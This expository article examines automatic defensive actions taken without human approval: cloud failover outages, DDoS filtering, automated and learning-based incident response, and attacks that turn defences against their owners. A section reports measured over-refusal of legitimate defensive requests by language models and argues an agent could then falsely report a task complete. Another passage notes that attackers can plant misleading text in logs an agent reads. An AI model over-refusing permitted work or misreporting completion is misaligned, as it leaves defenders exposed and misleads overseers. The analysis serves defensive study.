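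Requiring a person's approval would have helped here, because the connection would have recovered before anyone could answer. Suppose approval takes five minutes and harm is counted in minutes of disruption. The threshold for acting without approval is C/(C + L), where C is the harm from acting unnecessarily, here 1,451, and L is the harm from waiting, here 5. Orchestrator should therefore have moved the databases immediately only if the probability that the break would last was more than 99.6 per cent. If a minute of degraded service is only a tenth as bad as a minute of total outage, the threshold is still about 97 per cent.

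GitHub concluded that its failover software, Orchestrator, had "behaved as configured". The company kept automatic failover within a region, which it considered generally safe, but planned to stop Orchestrator from moving the main databases to another region.

Facebook (2021) described an outage in which an automatic reaction made an existing failure worse. On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected all of the company's data centres from each other. A bug stopped an auditing tool from blocking the command. Communications of the ACM noted that Facebook never specified the command, the tool or the bug.

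Facebook's smaller sites ran name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If a name server could not reach the data centres, it withdrew the routes that led to it, so that users would go to a working site instead. This works well when only one site has a problem. That day every site lost its connection to the data centres and withdrew its routes, so nobody could reach the name servers even though they were still running.

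Losing the data centres would have taken down Facebook's services even without the withdrawal. The withdrawal mainly hampered repairs, because many internal tools also depended on the name servers. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them further.

### Health checks that removed healthy machines

In October 2025 an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, included a failure of automation and a separate failure of automatic protection. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the first to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. For reliability, three copies of one program applied address updates independently. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up,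 which left the database's main address in northern Virginia empty. The programs could not repair the record, so staff had to correct it by hand, which took from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October until 2:25 a.m.

The second failure came a few hours later. AWS's load balancers spread incoming traffic over many servers and remove any that fail a health check. Because of a backlog from the first failure, new servers went into service before their network settings had arrived. They alternately failed and passed the checks, although the machines were healthy. This overloaded the checking system, and the delayed checks triggered failovers that took whole groups of servers out of use. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 a.m. and switched off automatic failover at 9:36, which brought the healthy servers back.

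Microsoft's Azure cloud had a similar failure on 29 September 2026. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), an update in Sweden cleared stored data at a busy hour, and requests to a service behind Azure's AI products rose to about 20 times normal. The servers ran out of network connections and could not reach their database. The health check required a database connection, so it restarted the servers. Each restart left fewer servers to share the load, which made the others more likely to fail.

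By 13:55, almost four hours into the outage, engineers had confirmed that the database was healthy. They tried adding servers and computing power, but neither helped much. At 15:40 they removed the database connection from the health check, and service recovered within 18 minutes.

In a second Azure incident, which began the next day, an automatic action also ended part of the damage. When a restriction expired, a large number of delayed updates went out at once. Some gateways, which link customers' own networks to Azure, passed their health checks before they had loaded their routes. The update then moved on to the backup gateways, and some customers lost both. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch the routes, the gateways loaded the last configuration that had worked and reconnected without human help.

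### Safe for one machine, harmful for all

| Incident | Automatic rule | Why it did harm | What the operator changed or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2018 | Replace a main database that is cut off | The break lasted 43 seconds, and the replacement was across the country | No replacement from another region |
| Facebook, 2021 | Withdraw a name server that cannot reach the data centres | All of them lost the data centres together | Drills that simulate the loss of the whole internal network |
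| Optus, 2023 | Disconnect a router that receives too many routes | About 90 routers received the same routes | Gateways that stop large routing changes |
| AT&T, 2024 | Cut off the core when a fault spreads | It disconnected every phone | The missing control, and enforced peer review |
| AWS load balancers, 2025 | Remove servers that fail a health check | Healthy servers failed it | A limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove |
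| Azure in Sweden, 2026 | Restart a server that cannot reach its database | Restarts increased the load on the rest | A health check that ignores the database |

In the Facebook, Optus and Azure cases, each machine followed a rule that would have been sensible if only that machine had a problem. Simultaneous antivirus updates caused outages in much the same way. The GitHub and AT&T cases differ slightly, because the software made one decision that applied to a large part of the network.

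A system can tell a local fault from a general one only by comparing measurements from several machines. Suppose each of 100 servers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in any given minute. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that 50 occur in the same minute is practically zero. When 50 fail their checks together, the cause is almost certainly something they share, such as the database or the check itself, so restarting them is unlikely to help.

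AWS's "velocity control" lets software remove a few servers without human approval but stops it from removing most of them. Such a limit is less suitable against attacks, because many machines may be compromised at once. If a defence could isolate no more than a tenth of a company's machines, a worm as fast as Slammer would be free to spread among the rest.

### Why recovery takes longer than the action

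A machine can carry out a single command to disconnect on its own, but reconnecting it requires other systems to check its identity, assign it resources and send it data. Operators build those systems for ordinary days, when only a few machines reconnect at a time.

A backlog of requests can also stop a system from doing any useful work. If a registration system handles 1,000 requests per second in order of arrival, and phones time out and retry after 30 seconds, a request succeeds only if fewer than about 30,000 others are ahead of it. If a million phones send requests at once, the first 30,000 succeed. The rest time out and send new requests, which join the queue behind 970,000 expired ones. Unless the system discards the expired requests, it spends the next 16 minutes answering them, and the new requests expire in turn. If it had admitted only as many phones at a time as it could serve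 before they timed out, it could have registered all million in about 17 minutes.

AWS described almost exactly this process. After the database returned, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew its control of each one. There were so many servers that the renewals timed out before they finished, and the software queued them again. AWS called the result "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for ending it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit new work and restart the managing computers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 the software had control of every server again.

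Facebook had practised for this problem in drills that took an entire data centre or region offline. Its engineers brought services back gradually, partly because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems. Optus also restored traffic to its mobile network in steps.

### Filtering traffic floods

The strongest evidence for acting without human approval comes from defences against distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of hijacked devices flood a website or network with traffic. Large providers first spread the flood over many data centres so that no single site absorbs all of it. At each site, software searches a small random sample of packets for a fingerprint, a combination of features that the flood's packets share, such as an unusual length or port number. When enough traffic matches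 the fingerprint, the software installs a filter that drops matching packets before they reach the customer's servers. It removes the filter when the flood ends.

Sampling is fast because floods are so large. If the software inspects one packet in 10,000, a flood of a billion packets per second provides 100,000 examples in the first second.

Cloudflare (2026), which protects more than a fifth of the web, counted 23.2 million attacks on the lower layers of its network in the first half of 2026, of which 935 exceeded one terabit (a trillion bits) per second. It has seen record-breaking floods that lasted only 35 seconds. In the third quarter, it stopped another 18.2 million attacks, about 8,200 an hour, without human intervention, and 96 per cent of them ended within ten minutes. If a person had needed five minutes to approve each response, Cloudflare would have needed nearly 700 people on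 duty at all times.

Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* puts the largest attack on record at 31.4 terabits per second, up from 7.3 in May 2025 and 5.6 at the end of 2024. Fast decisions alone would not have been enough against floods of this size, because a filter can't help once the incoming line is full. Cloudflare puts its total capacity at 500 terabits per second, about 16 times the record.

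These figures come from Cloudflare, which sells the protection, and they depend on what it counts as one attack. Gibson (2026), in *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks*, reports that NetScout, a competitor, recorded 9.1 million attacks worldwide in the same six months, well under half the number Cloudflare counted on its own network. The claim that the defences work is easier to believe than the exact totals, because customers and outsiders would notice if large websites kept going down.

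Filters against denial-of-service floods avoid the base-rate problem that makes most automatic alarms unreliable, because nearly all the traffic to the target during a large flood is hostile. If 99 per cent of the packets belong to the attack, and a filter catches them all but wrongly drops 1 per cent of the harmless ones, then 99.99 per cent of the packets it drops are hostile. The harmless packets it drops might not have arrived anyway, so dropping them does little extra harm.

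Small floods are harder to identify because they can resemble a rush of real visitors, such as when concert tickets go on sale. Cloudflare reported that 98 per cent of the attacks in the third quarter stayed below one gigabit per second, but it did not report how often its filters blocked legitimate traffic.

Removing an automatic defence can cause problems even when it has filtered an attack successfully. On 30 July 2024 many customers could not reach Azure and other Microsoft services. The Stack quoted Microsoft's first explanation, that an error in its defences had "amplified the impact of the attack". But according to Microsoft's later review, which the cloud company Workspot reproduced in *Azure Network Infrastructure*, the flood of attack traffic lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC, and the automatic defence stopped it with minimal effect on customers.

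The outage began an hour later, as the defence was returning traffic to its normal routes. A local power failure kept one European site from receiving the updated routes, so traffic within Europe continued to pass through the filtering system. This would have been harmless on its own, but an older configuration error also sent traffic from outside Europe to the same system, which became congested. The flood was already over, so the defence had not amplified it.

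Engineers restored most connections by 13:58. According to *Post Incident Review (PIR)*, a later timeline of the incident, they then found a device in Europe that was still attracting traffic after the network's control system had sent it a command to stop. The device did not respond when they tried to resend the command, and it took them until 19:32 to remove it safely from the network.

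## Response agents in security operations, 2018–2026

Security operations centres, which look for intruders, have been slower to let software act alone than defenders who filter traffic floods. Filters can detect a flood by its volume, but an intruder who logs in with a stolen password leaves only a few odd events among millions of ordinary ones. Locking the account also locks out its rightful owner. The centres began with fixed rules and moved on to commercial products that weigh many signals together. Researchers are now testing agents that learn from experience or run on language models.

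### From playbooks to combined signals

A typical playbook isolates a laptop as soon as its antivirus program reports ransomware, then disables the user's account and opens a ticket. Staff can read the rule and know exactly what it will do. But a single alert triggers it, so it is wrong as often as that alert is. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) adds that static rules work less well when workloads and attacks change. Software also runs playbooks as written, whereas analysts, as Barbieri and colleagues point out, often adapt them as they go.

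Prinos and Brush (2026), of the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, report that the leading products for protecting laptops and servers now include autonomous components that decide when to act. These components work alongside customer-configured rules and increasingly replace them. The products need less upkeep as a result, but customers can no longer tell in advance from the rules what the products will do.

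Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, which Microsoft (2025) says was introduced in 2023, is a well-documented example. The system combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. According to Microsoft, the models used in these steps include neural networks, decision trees and small language models.

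The product takes a containment action only if the detector behind the decision has a precision of at least 99 per cent, which Microsoft measures on data from customers' networks. To meet this standard on a network with 10 attacks among a million harmless events a day, a detector that catches every attack could raise only one false alarm per ten million harmless events. New detectors first run in audit mode, without acting, and Microsoft then releases them in stages.

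The actions differ in how much they disrupt. The product can disable an account everywhere, or "contain" it, so that protected machines block its logins and file requests while the account stays active. It can also make protected machines stop communicating with a suspicious device. Since 2026 it can isolate the device itself, cutting off nearly all traffic except the connection to Microsoft's security services. This isolation expires after a set time, and the feature was still in preview in May.

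According to Microsoft, staff can reverse an action sooner by selecting it in the list of past actions and choosing "Undo". They can also exempt particular users, devices or addresses beforehand, though Microsoft advises against it because attackers could exploit the exemptions.

### What the vendor reports and what outsiders have seen

Microsoft has reported disrupting 35,000 incidents a month, and containing 120,000 accounts and saving more than 180,000 devices in six months. If 1 per cent of the disruptions were mistakes, that would be 350 a month across all customers. This estimate is rough, because the 1 per cent comes from a 99 per cent accuracy figure for detectors, and one incident may involve several detectors. Microsoft also decides which detections count as correct. In the same announcement, Microsoft states that customers' likelihood of having their files encrypted fell by 300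 per cent, but a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100 per cent.

Even so, 99 per cent precision would justify most containment. Under the break-even rule, acting is worthwhile unless a wrong containment does more than 99 times as much harm as a right one prevents. But the average can hide bad cases, because a detector that is right 99 times about office laptops and wrong once about the main login server still meets the 99 per cent standard.

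Microsoft also published a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20, the product selected isolation at 09:25:02, and the device was off the network at 09:25:28. The response took 128 seconds, 102 of which passed before isolation was selected. This is far quicker than the 29 minutes that the intruders in CrowdStrike's data took on average to reach a second machine, but slower than the fastest, who needed 27 seconds. Microsoft chose which case to publish, so it may not be typical.

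There is little independent evidence. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, examines Microsoft Defender from outside the company. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts a real incident from the paper. In spring 2025 an employee typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that Defender was responsible, so they mistook the spreading restrictions for an attack and called in the security leadership.

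The containment was correct, so the incident would not count against Microsoft's precision figure, but the confusion still caused an emergency at the organisation. The incident also weakens the argument that people can supervise automatic containment and reverse it if necessary, because they must first recognise that it has happened. In a laboratory test, Enriquez deliberately caused the product to disable all 18 accounts on a network, including the administrator's. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper and told CSO Online that switching the feature off "materially increases risk".

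Since the late 2010s, the British company Darktrace has sold a comparable product that learns each device's usual behaviour and can block connections that depart from it. Most of the public evidence comes from the company's own case studies, which have the same weakness as the QNET timeline.

### Training a defender by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program to defend a network without anyone writing rules or labelling correct responses. At each step, the program receives a description of the network (the state), or as much of it as the sensors reveal. It chooses an action, such as isolating a machine, and receives a score (the reward). Over many steps in a simulator, it adjusts its policy, which links states to actions, to increase the total reward.

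The result depends heavily on the reward. If designers penalise only the machines that an attacker takes over, the best policy is to switch off the whole network at the start. They therefore charge for disruption too. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost at each step was

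sum of (C + I) over compromised machines + sum of A over machines shut down + sum of A/2 over machines blocked.

The payroll server, for example, had ratings of 2, 5 and 5. The defender lost 7 points a step when an attacker controlled it, 5 when it was shut down, and 2.5 when its traffic to other parts of the network was blocked. Leaving aside any spread to other machines, shutting it down in advance is worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover exceeds 5/7, or 71 per cent, and blocking its traffic only if the chance exceeds 36 per cent. The file server had ratings of 2, 2 and 4, so the defender lost as many points when it was shut down as when an attacker controlled it.

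Much of the early research centred on the CAGE challenges, contests that defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States began in 2021. Entrants submitted programs to defend a simulated network, and reinforcement-learning agents won the first two contests. This showed that agents could learn the task, but not that they could protect a real network. Nyberg and colleagues note that most studies using such simulators never test the agent outside them, often because the simulator is too abstract for the agent's training to transfer. Researchers also commonly test an agent on the same problem they used to train it.

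### The Vejde evaluation

A few teams had tested trained defence agents on virtual machines running real operating systems, but with fewer than ten machines. Most of these agents also required a fixed list of machines, so adding a laptop meant retraining them. Nyberg and colleagues, from Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, addressed both problems with Vejde, a software library for reinforcement learning. Vejde represents a network as a set of facts, such as which machine belongs to which subnet. The agent learns about types of machines and how they relate, rather than individual machines, so it can act on a machine it has never encountered.

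The test network had 37 virtual machines in four subnets and imitated an organisation that maintains equipment, buys spare parts and pays salaries. Simulated employees exchanged emails, opened files and used remote desktops, and a simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other machines. This harmless activity set off false alarms, as it would in a real office.

An automated attack tool called Lore had two hours to break in. In its "Guided" setting, it attacked only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "Exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and could use more techniques. The researchers had forgotten to install monitoring on the log server where Lore started. Defenders could neither observe nor act on that server, so none could expel Lore completely.

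Every 30 seconds, the defender received any new alerts and could shut down one machine or block its traffic to other subnets. It could not undo either action, so a mistake in the first minutes kept causing harm for the rest of the two hours.

Nyberg and colleagues compared four automatic defenders in 134 runs. One did nothing, and another used a simple heuristic to shut down or block whatever an alert pointed to. The other two were Vejde agents. One was trained in a simulator without false alarms, and the other was trained with errors, so that each kind of attack signal had a 1 per cent chance of appearing falsely and a 1 per cent chance of going missing. Five people with experience of reading logs did the same task, three against Guided and two against Exploratory. The table gives the average total cost, so lower is better.

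| Defender | Guided, no simulated users | Guided, with users | Exploratory, no simulated users | Exploratory, with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Heuristic | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Vejde | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Vejde trained with errors | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

The Vejde agent trained with errors beat the heuristic in all four conditions. The Vejde agent trained without errors lost to the heuristic in all four, so learning alone did not help. That agent and the heuristic also did worse than an idle defender in every condition. Similarly, five of the seven machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge scored less than an idle machine would have.

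The trained agents lost because they overreacted, not because they missed the attack. Against Guided with users present, the agent trained without errors held the cost of compromised machines to 1,435, half the idle defender's figure, but its own actions cost 11,770, about as much as shutting down ten of the most important machines for the full two hours. The actions of the agent trained with errors cost 4,157, and the people's cost 815.

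False alarms explain most of the overreaction. In runs without an attacker, each attack signal appeared falsely in 1.7 per cent of the 30-second steps when there were no simulated users, and in 3.3 per cent when there were. Even the more cautious agent had trained with a false-alarm rate of only 1 per cent. Against Guided, adding users raised that agent's penalties by about 80 per cent and roughly doubled those of the heuristic and the other agent. The setup was part of the problem, because the researchers had linked most alerts to an attack signal regardless of what triggered them. Linking alerts more selectively would have produced fewer false alarms, but might have missed more of the attack.

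Whether the better agent is worth using also depends on how heavily the organisation weighs a compromise. Against Guided with users present, on the published averages, a compromise would have to count 3.4 times as heavily for the agent to match doing nothing. Without users, 1.25 times would be enough. Against Exploratory, which took over many more machines, the agent already did much better than doing nothing, but its results varied widely because in some runs it let Lore into the employees' part of the network.

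The people had by far the lowest costs against Exploratory and roughly matched the idle defender against Guided. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, and they could search the alerts on a dashboard, while the agents received only a simplified summary. But the gap is large, mainly because the people avoided needless action. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the approach is still "far from being practical to a real organization", mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts. Removing some machines before a run did not significantly change any defender's results, which gives some support to the idea that an agent need not be retrained whenever the network changes.

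The researchers also list mishaps that would matter in a real deployment. In an early version, blocking a machine also blocked its alerts, so the defender could no longer observe it. Simulated employees switched machines that the defender had shut down back on, until the researchers removed that ability. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the agent proceeded as if they had. For several rounds Lore was broken, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the error only when the idle defender also did very well.

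### Language models as responders

A language model needs no training on a particular network, and it can read logs without anyone first converting them into a fixed list of signals. In trials, PocketAgents contained a simulated ransomware attack in 13 of 18 runs. Barbieri and colleagues report that the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first instructions, not counting the time the sensor took to raise the alert. In those 13 runs, the attacker got no further than the first machine and stole nothing. In the other five, it infected seven machines and stole four files.

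GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models, contained the attack in all six of its runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two. Agents looking for the attacker's control server succeeded in eight of nine runs, compared with five of nine for those looking for stolen data leaving the network. With only three runs of one attack for each combination of model and task, these numbers cannot rank the models reliably.

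In one run, a single outside address was receiving both harmless monitoring data and the attacker's traffic. A simple rule that blocked the whole address would have cut off the monitoring, but the model looked at which program was sending the data and to which port, and the system blocked only the attacker's connection. All 13 blocks hit the right target. However, because every run included an attack, the trials could not test for the Vejde agents' worst weakness, which was acting on harmless activity.

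Results from other tests are mixed. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes IRCopilot, which divides the work of responding to an incident among several language-model roles and outperformed simpler designs on several benchmarks. The survey also describes a test in which leading models failed badly to find the times of malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. An agent that responds well once a sensor has identified the right machine may therefore be of little use for finding the intruder. Attackers can also mislead an agent by planting text in the logs it reads.

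### When the model refuses to help

Developers train language models to refuse requests that could help criminals, but defenders ask about the same malware and flaws. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse defenders. They examined how three models from 2024 answered 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams in the United States defend live systems against professional attackers.

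The models refused 12.2 per cent of all requests. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack), 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malware, 18.9 per cent of those about responding to an incident, and none of those about reading logs. These figures include vague answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of all requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent. Newer models may behave differently.

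The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the rest. But the published rates imply that only about one request in 20 contained such words, so most refusals involved requests without them. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals much better from a numerical representation of a request's overall meaning than from a list of suspicious words. Refusal apparently depends on how closely a request resembles a harmful one.

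Models refused requests more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out the authorisation, and the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. Attackers often pretend to have permission, and the models may have learned to associate such claims with misuse. This would be awkward for response agents, whose standing instructions usually state that they are authorised to defend the network.

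A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent may fail silently. It might detect an intrusion, be refused when it asks how to secure the machine, carry on with the next step and report the task as complete while the machine is still exposed. They did not test agents, so their study does not measure how often this happens.

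In PocketAgents, a strict format check would at least expose a refusal, because a refusal would contain no valid report and the system would record a failed check instead of a completed response. Any staff monitoring the system could then step in. In the four trials where the report failed this check for other reasons, the system recorded the failure correctly, but the attack still succeeded.

### How much software acts alone in 2026

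Most language-model agents for defence still rely on a person to approve or carry out actions. Shahriar and colleagues classified 35 defensive research systems by how much they do without approval. Five only make recommendations, 15 assist an analyst, and ten carry out parts of a task but need approval at critical points. The remaining five (14 per cent) work from start to finish on their own, compared with 39 of 47 systems built for attack (83 per cent).

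The 14 per cent figure probably overstates how many agents contain attacks on their own, because one of the five helps analysts interpret threat reports and cannot disconnect anyone. The survey found 27 papers on detecting attacks but only six on responding to them. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the caution to the consequences of a wrong action, not to a lack of ability.

Research prototypes are a poor guide to what companies run. Microsoft's 35,000 disruptions a month, if that figure is roughly right, are all containment actions taken without prior approval. Unattended response is therefore common in 2026, but it comes mainly from products with a short list of permitted actions and a high threshold for using them. Microsoft's newer language-model agents mostly do other work, such as sorting reports of suspicious emails and searching for missed threats. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*,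 a November 2026 design for its customers, lets agents investigate and recommend but leaves high-impact actions to people.

### More attacks, and faster ones

Attackers have fewer reasons than defenders to wait for human approval. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Google's threat researchers had found in November that some attackers were using language models to discover and exploit flaws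 with no person involved, according to Microsoft.

These reports strengthen the case for acting without approval. Faster attacks can do more damage while a defender waits, and more attacks make each alarm more likely to be real. If the network with 10 attacks among a million harmless events had 20 instead, the same detector's precision would double from about 1 to 2 per cent. Google's researchers also found that many of the automated attacks leave traces that defenders can recognise, which should make them easier to detect.

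But the National Cyber Security Centre also found that the attacks were new only in being faster, cheaper and more persistent, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. An organisation that installs patches promptly and secures its logins will face fewer emergencies in which its software must either leave an intruder in the network or cause an outage.

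## Turning an automatic defence against its owner, 2003–2026

Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords in a row. This stops criminals from guessing passwords, but it also lets anyone who knows a username lock the owner out by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. Every defence that acts on evidence from outsiders has the same weakness, because an outsider can produce the evidence that triggers it.

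An attacker can use this weakness in three ways. They can make the defence harm legitimate users, as with the locked account. They can also make it miss a real attack or weaken the system it protects, for example by installing software with a known flaw. In the 2016 contest, one machine applied the same principle to attackers by planting decoy flaws to mislead them.

The break-even rule assumes that false alarms are accidents. In the earlier example of a network with 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, isolating an office laptop was worthwhile if more than 0.4 per cent of alarms were real. If an attacker adds 10,000 forged alarms, that share falls from about 1 per cent to 0.09 per cent, and isolation is no longer worthwhile. The attacker can also aim the forged alarms at machines where a wrong isolation does the most harm, such as a hospital's medication server.

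Much more of the evidence for these attacks comes from laboratory experiments than from the field. The clearest field case is an attack on the Tor network in 2024, and an incident involving Bitcoin in 2014 may be another. Some cases have probably gone unnoticed, because a defence that an attacker has tricked looks much like one that made an ordinary mistake. The experiments show that the attacks are possible but don't measure how often criminals use them.

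### Forged source addresses

Every packet on the internet carries a source address, but the sender fills it in and many networks never check it. An attacker can therefore send hostile packets that seem to come from someone else. If a firewall automatically blocks the apparent sender, it cuts off an innocent party. States face a related danger from false-flag attacks, which are meant to provoke them into retaliating against the wrong country.

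Tor hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through volunteer-run computers called relays. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the Tor Project's own account, reports that complaints began on 20 October 2024 that the servers listing Tor's relays were scanning other networks. Relay operators soon received similar complaints. An attacker was sending connection requests with the addresses of Tor machines forged as the sender. *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (Osservatorio Nessuno, 2024) reports that the attacker deliberately targeted decoy machines and networks whose detection systems send complaints, sometimes automatically.

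The complaints went to the companies that host the relays, such as Hetzner and OVH. A few relays went offline temporarily, but Tor's users noticed nothing. Investigators found the source of the forged packets and shut it down on 7 November, but some hosting companies were still blocking Tor addresses or had suspended relay operators' accounts. In the mailing-list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, one operator reported a new complaint from Hetzner based on just nine forged connection attempts over two days.

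This case was only partly automatic. Software sent many of the complaints, but gus does not say whether software or staff at the hosting companies suspended the relays. Human approval adds little protection if the person trusts an automatic complaint without checking it.

Better evidence would have exposed the forgery. Before two computers exchange data over an ordinary connection, the receiver sends a random number to the claimed source address, and the sender must return it. A forger doesn't receive this number and has about a one in four billion chance of guessing it. Without it, the forger can't complete the connection and try a password, yet the complaints described failed logins. A defence that blocks an address only after a completed connection therefore avoids acting on most forgeries. The hosting companies could also have checked their own traffic records, since most of the accused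 relays had sent no login traffic.

This check fails for attacks that need no reply, such as Slammer in 2003. Software that automatically blacklisted the machines Slammer infected could not have distinguished real source addresses from forged ones. A defender can still limit the damage by listing addresses that the software must never block, such as those of a company's name servers and payment provider. But an attacker who takes over a listed machine can then use it without being blocked.

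A rate limit on new blocks also helps. With a limit of 20 an hour, an attacker who forges thousands of addresses can cut off at most 20 innocent parties an hour. But the attacker can use up the limit with forgeries and then begin the real attack. Reaching the limit should therefore alert staff, who can decide whether to raise it.

### Poisoned signatures

Filtering by content avoids the problem of forged addresses because it does not depend on the sender's address. Fast worms left no time for people to write signatures, so researchers built programs to do it. These programs look for strings of bytes that are common in a pool of suspicious traffic and rare in a pool of ordinary traffic, but an attacker can influence both pools.

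*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) gave the name "allergy attack" to an attack that makes a signature-generating program block its own network's normal traffic. Suppose an online shop's program accepts a string as a signature if it appears in every suspicious sample and in fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary requests. An attacker behaves like a worm but sends copies of the shop's checkout request. Checkouts make up only 0.5 per cent of ordinary requests, so the program accepts a string from them as a signature. The firewall then drops few requests, but these include every checkout, so the shop can't sell anything.

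One countermeasure is to add a sample to the suspicious pool only if it exploits a flaw, which Vigilante's detectors could confirm. This would exclude a copied checkout request. But *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that a real worm can mislead the program even if every sample is correctly labelled.

Polygraph's designers attacked their own system, which generates worm signatures. One version builds its signature from all the strings that the worm samples have in common. If every copy of a worm carries 400 irrelevant strings, the signature requires those too. The attacker then leaves out one of them, and new copies no longer match. Polygraph has to catch a new copy to correct the signature, and the attacker then leaves out another string.

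Newsome and colleagues simulated this with a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 addresses at which Polygraph could observe the worm. Without the irrelevant strings, Polygraph needed five samples, and the worm infected about 0.5 per cent of the machines before the signature stopped it. The worm infected 33 per cent when the strings were included. In the simulation, each corrected signature reached every machine instantly, which favoured the defence.

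In a simpler version, the attacker does not need to know when the signature changes. Each copy of the worm includes each of α irrelevant strings with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ of these strings have appeared in every sample, so the signature requires all of them. The share of new copies that escape is therefore

1 − p^(αpˢ).

With 400 strings, each appearing in a given copy with a probability of 0.995, 70 per cent of copies still escape detection after the signature generator has analysed 100 samples, and 15 per cent after 500. Hamsa, a later generator that stops adding strings once a signature is specific enough, missed only 5 per cent of copies after 100 samples.

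Another version of Polygraph scores each string by how many times more common it is in worm samples than in ordinary traffic. It multiplies the scores of the strings in a request and blocks the request if the product exceeds a threshold. This version resists both attacks with irrelevant strings, but a worm can defeat it by including strings from legitimate requests.

The shop's checkout request might contain six distinctive strings, each found in 0.5 per cent of ordinary requests. If every copy of the worm includes three of the six at random, each string appears in half the worm samples and scores 100. If the worm's essential code appears in one ordinary sample in 100,000, it scores 100,000. A copy of the worm then scores 100³ × 100,000, or 10¹¹, but an innocent checkout request contains all six strings and scores 100⁶, or 10¹². Any threshold low enough to stop the worm also stops the checkouts.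 Collecting more samples doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved limits on how quickly any learning-based generator can find a correct signature when an attacker chooses the samples.

The more promising response is to study the flaw instead of the attacker's text. In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) analysed the vulnerable program to determine which inputs exploit the flaw. Adding an irrelevant string to an input doesn't change whether it exploits the flaw, and a normal checkout request doesn't exploit anything. This method needs a copy of the vulnerable program, whereas a program that only compares strings can run at a network's entrance without one.

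These were all laboratory attacks on research systems. In 2006, Newsome and colleagues noted that automatic generators of worm signatures were not yet in wide use. In 2007, Symantec's automated signature-writing system accidentally disabled computers in China, which gives an idea of the damage a deliberately poisoned signature could do.

### Making antivirus software remove harmless files

An attacker can also put text that matches an existing signature into somebody else's file. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues tested this on four commercial antivirus products and the open-source scanner ClamAV in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017). They worked out approximate signatures by changing parts of known malware and checking whether each product still recognised it.

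On average, 38 per cent of the signatures were simple patterns of bytes. The researchers copied these patterns into harmless programs, and the products flagged 68 per cent of these programs. The rate ranged from 23 per cent for one commercial product to 95 per cent for ClamAV. These were false alarms, triggered by bytes that the programs never ran as malware.

An outsider does not need access to a computer to place such a fragment, because many programs store what strangers send them. The researchers demonstrated three attacks, each against a different product:

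- Linux records the usernames of failed logins in a file. A username that matched a signature could make ClamAV remove the file, along with the evidence that someone had been guessing passwords.
- The mail program Thunderbird keeps many messages in one file. A single email could lead the antivirus program to delete or quarantine the whole inbox.
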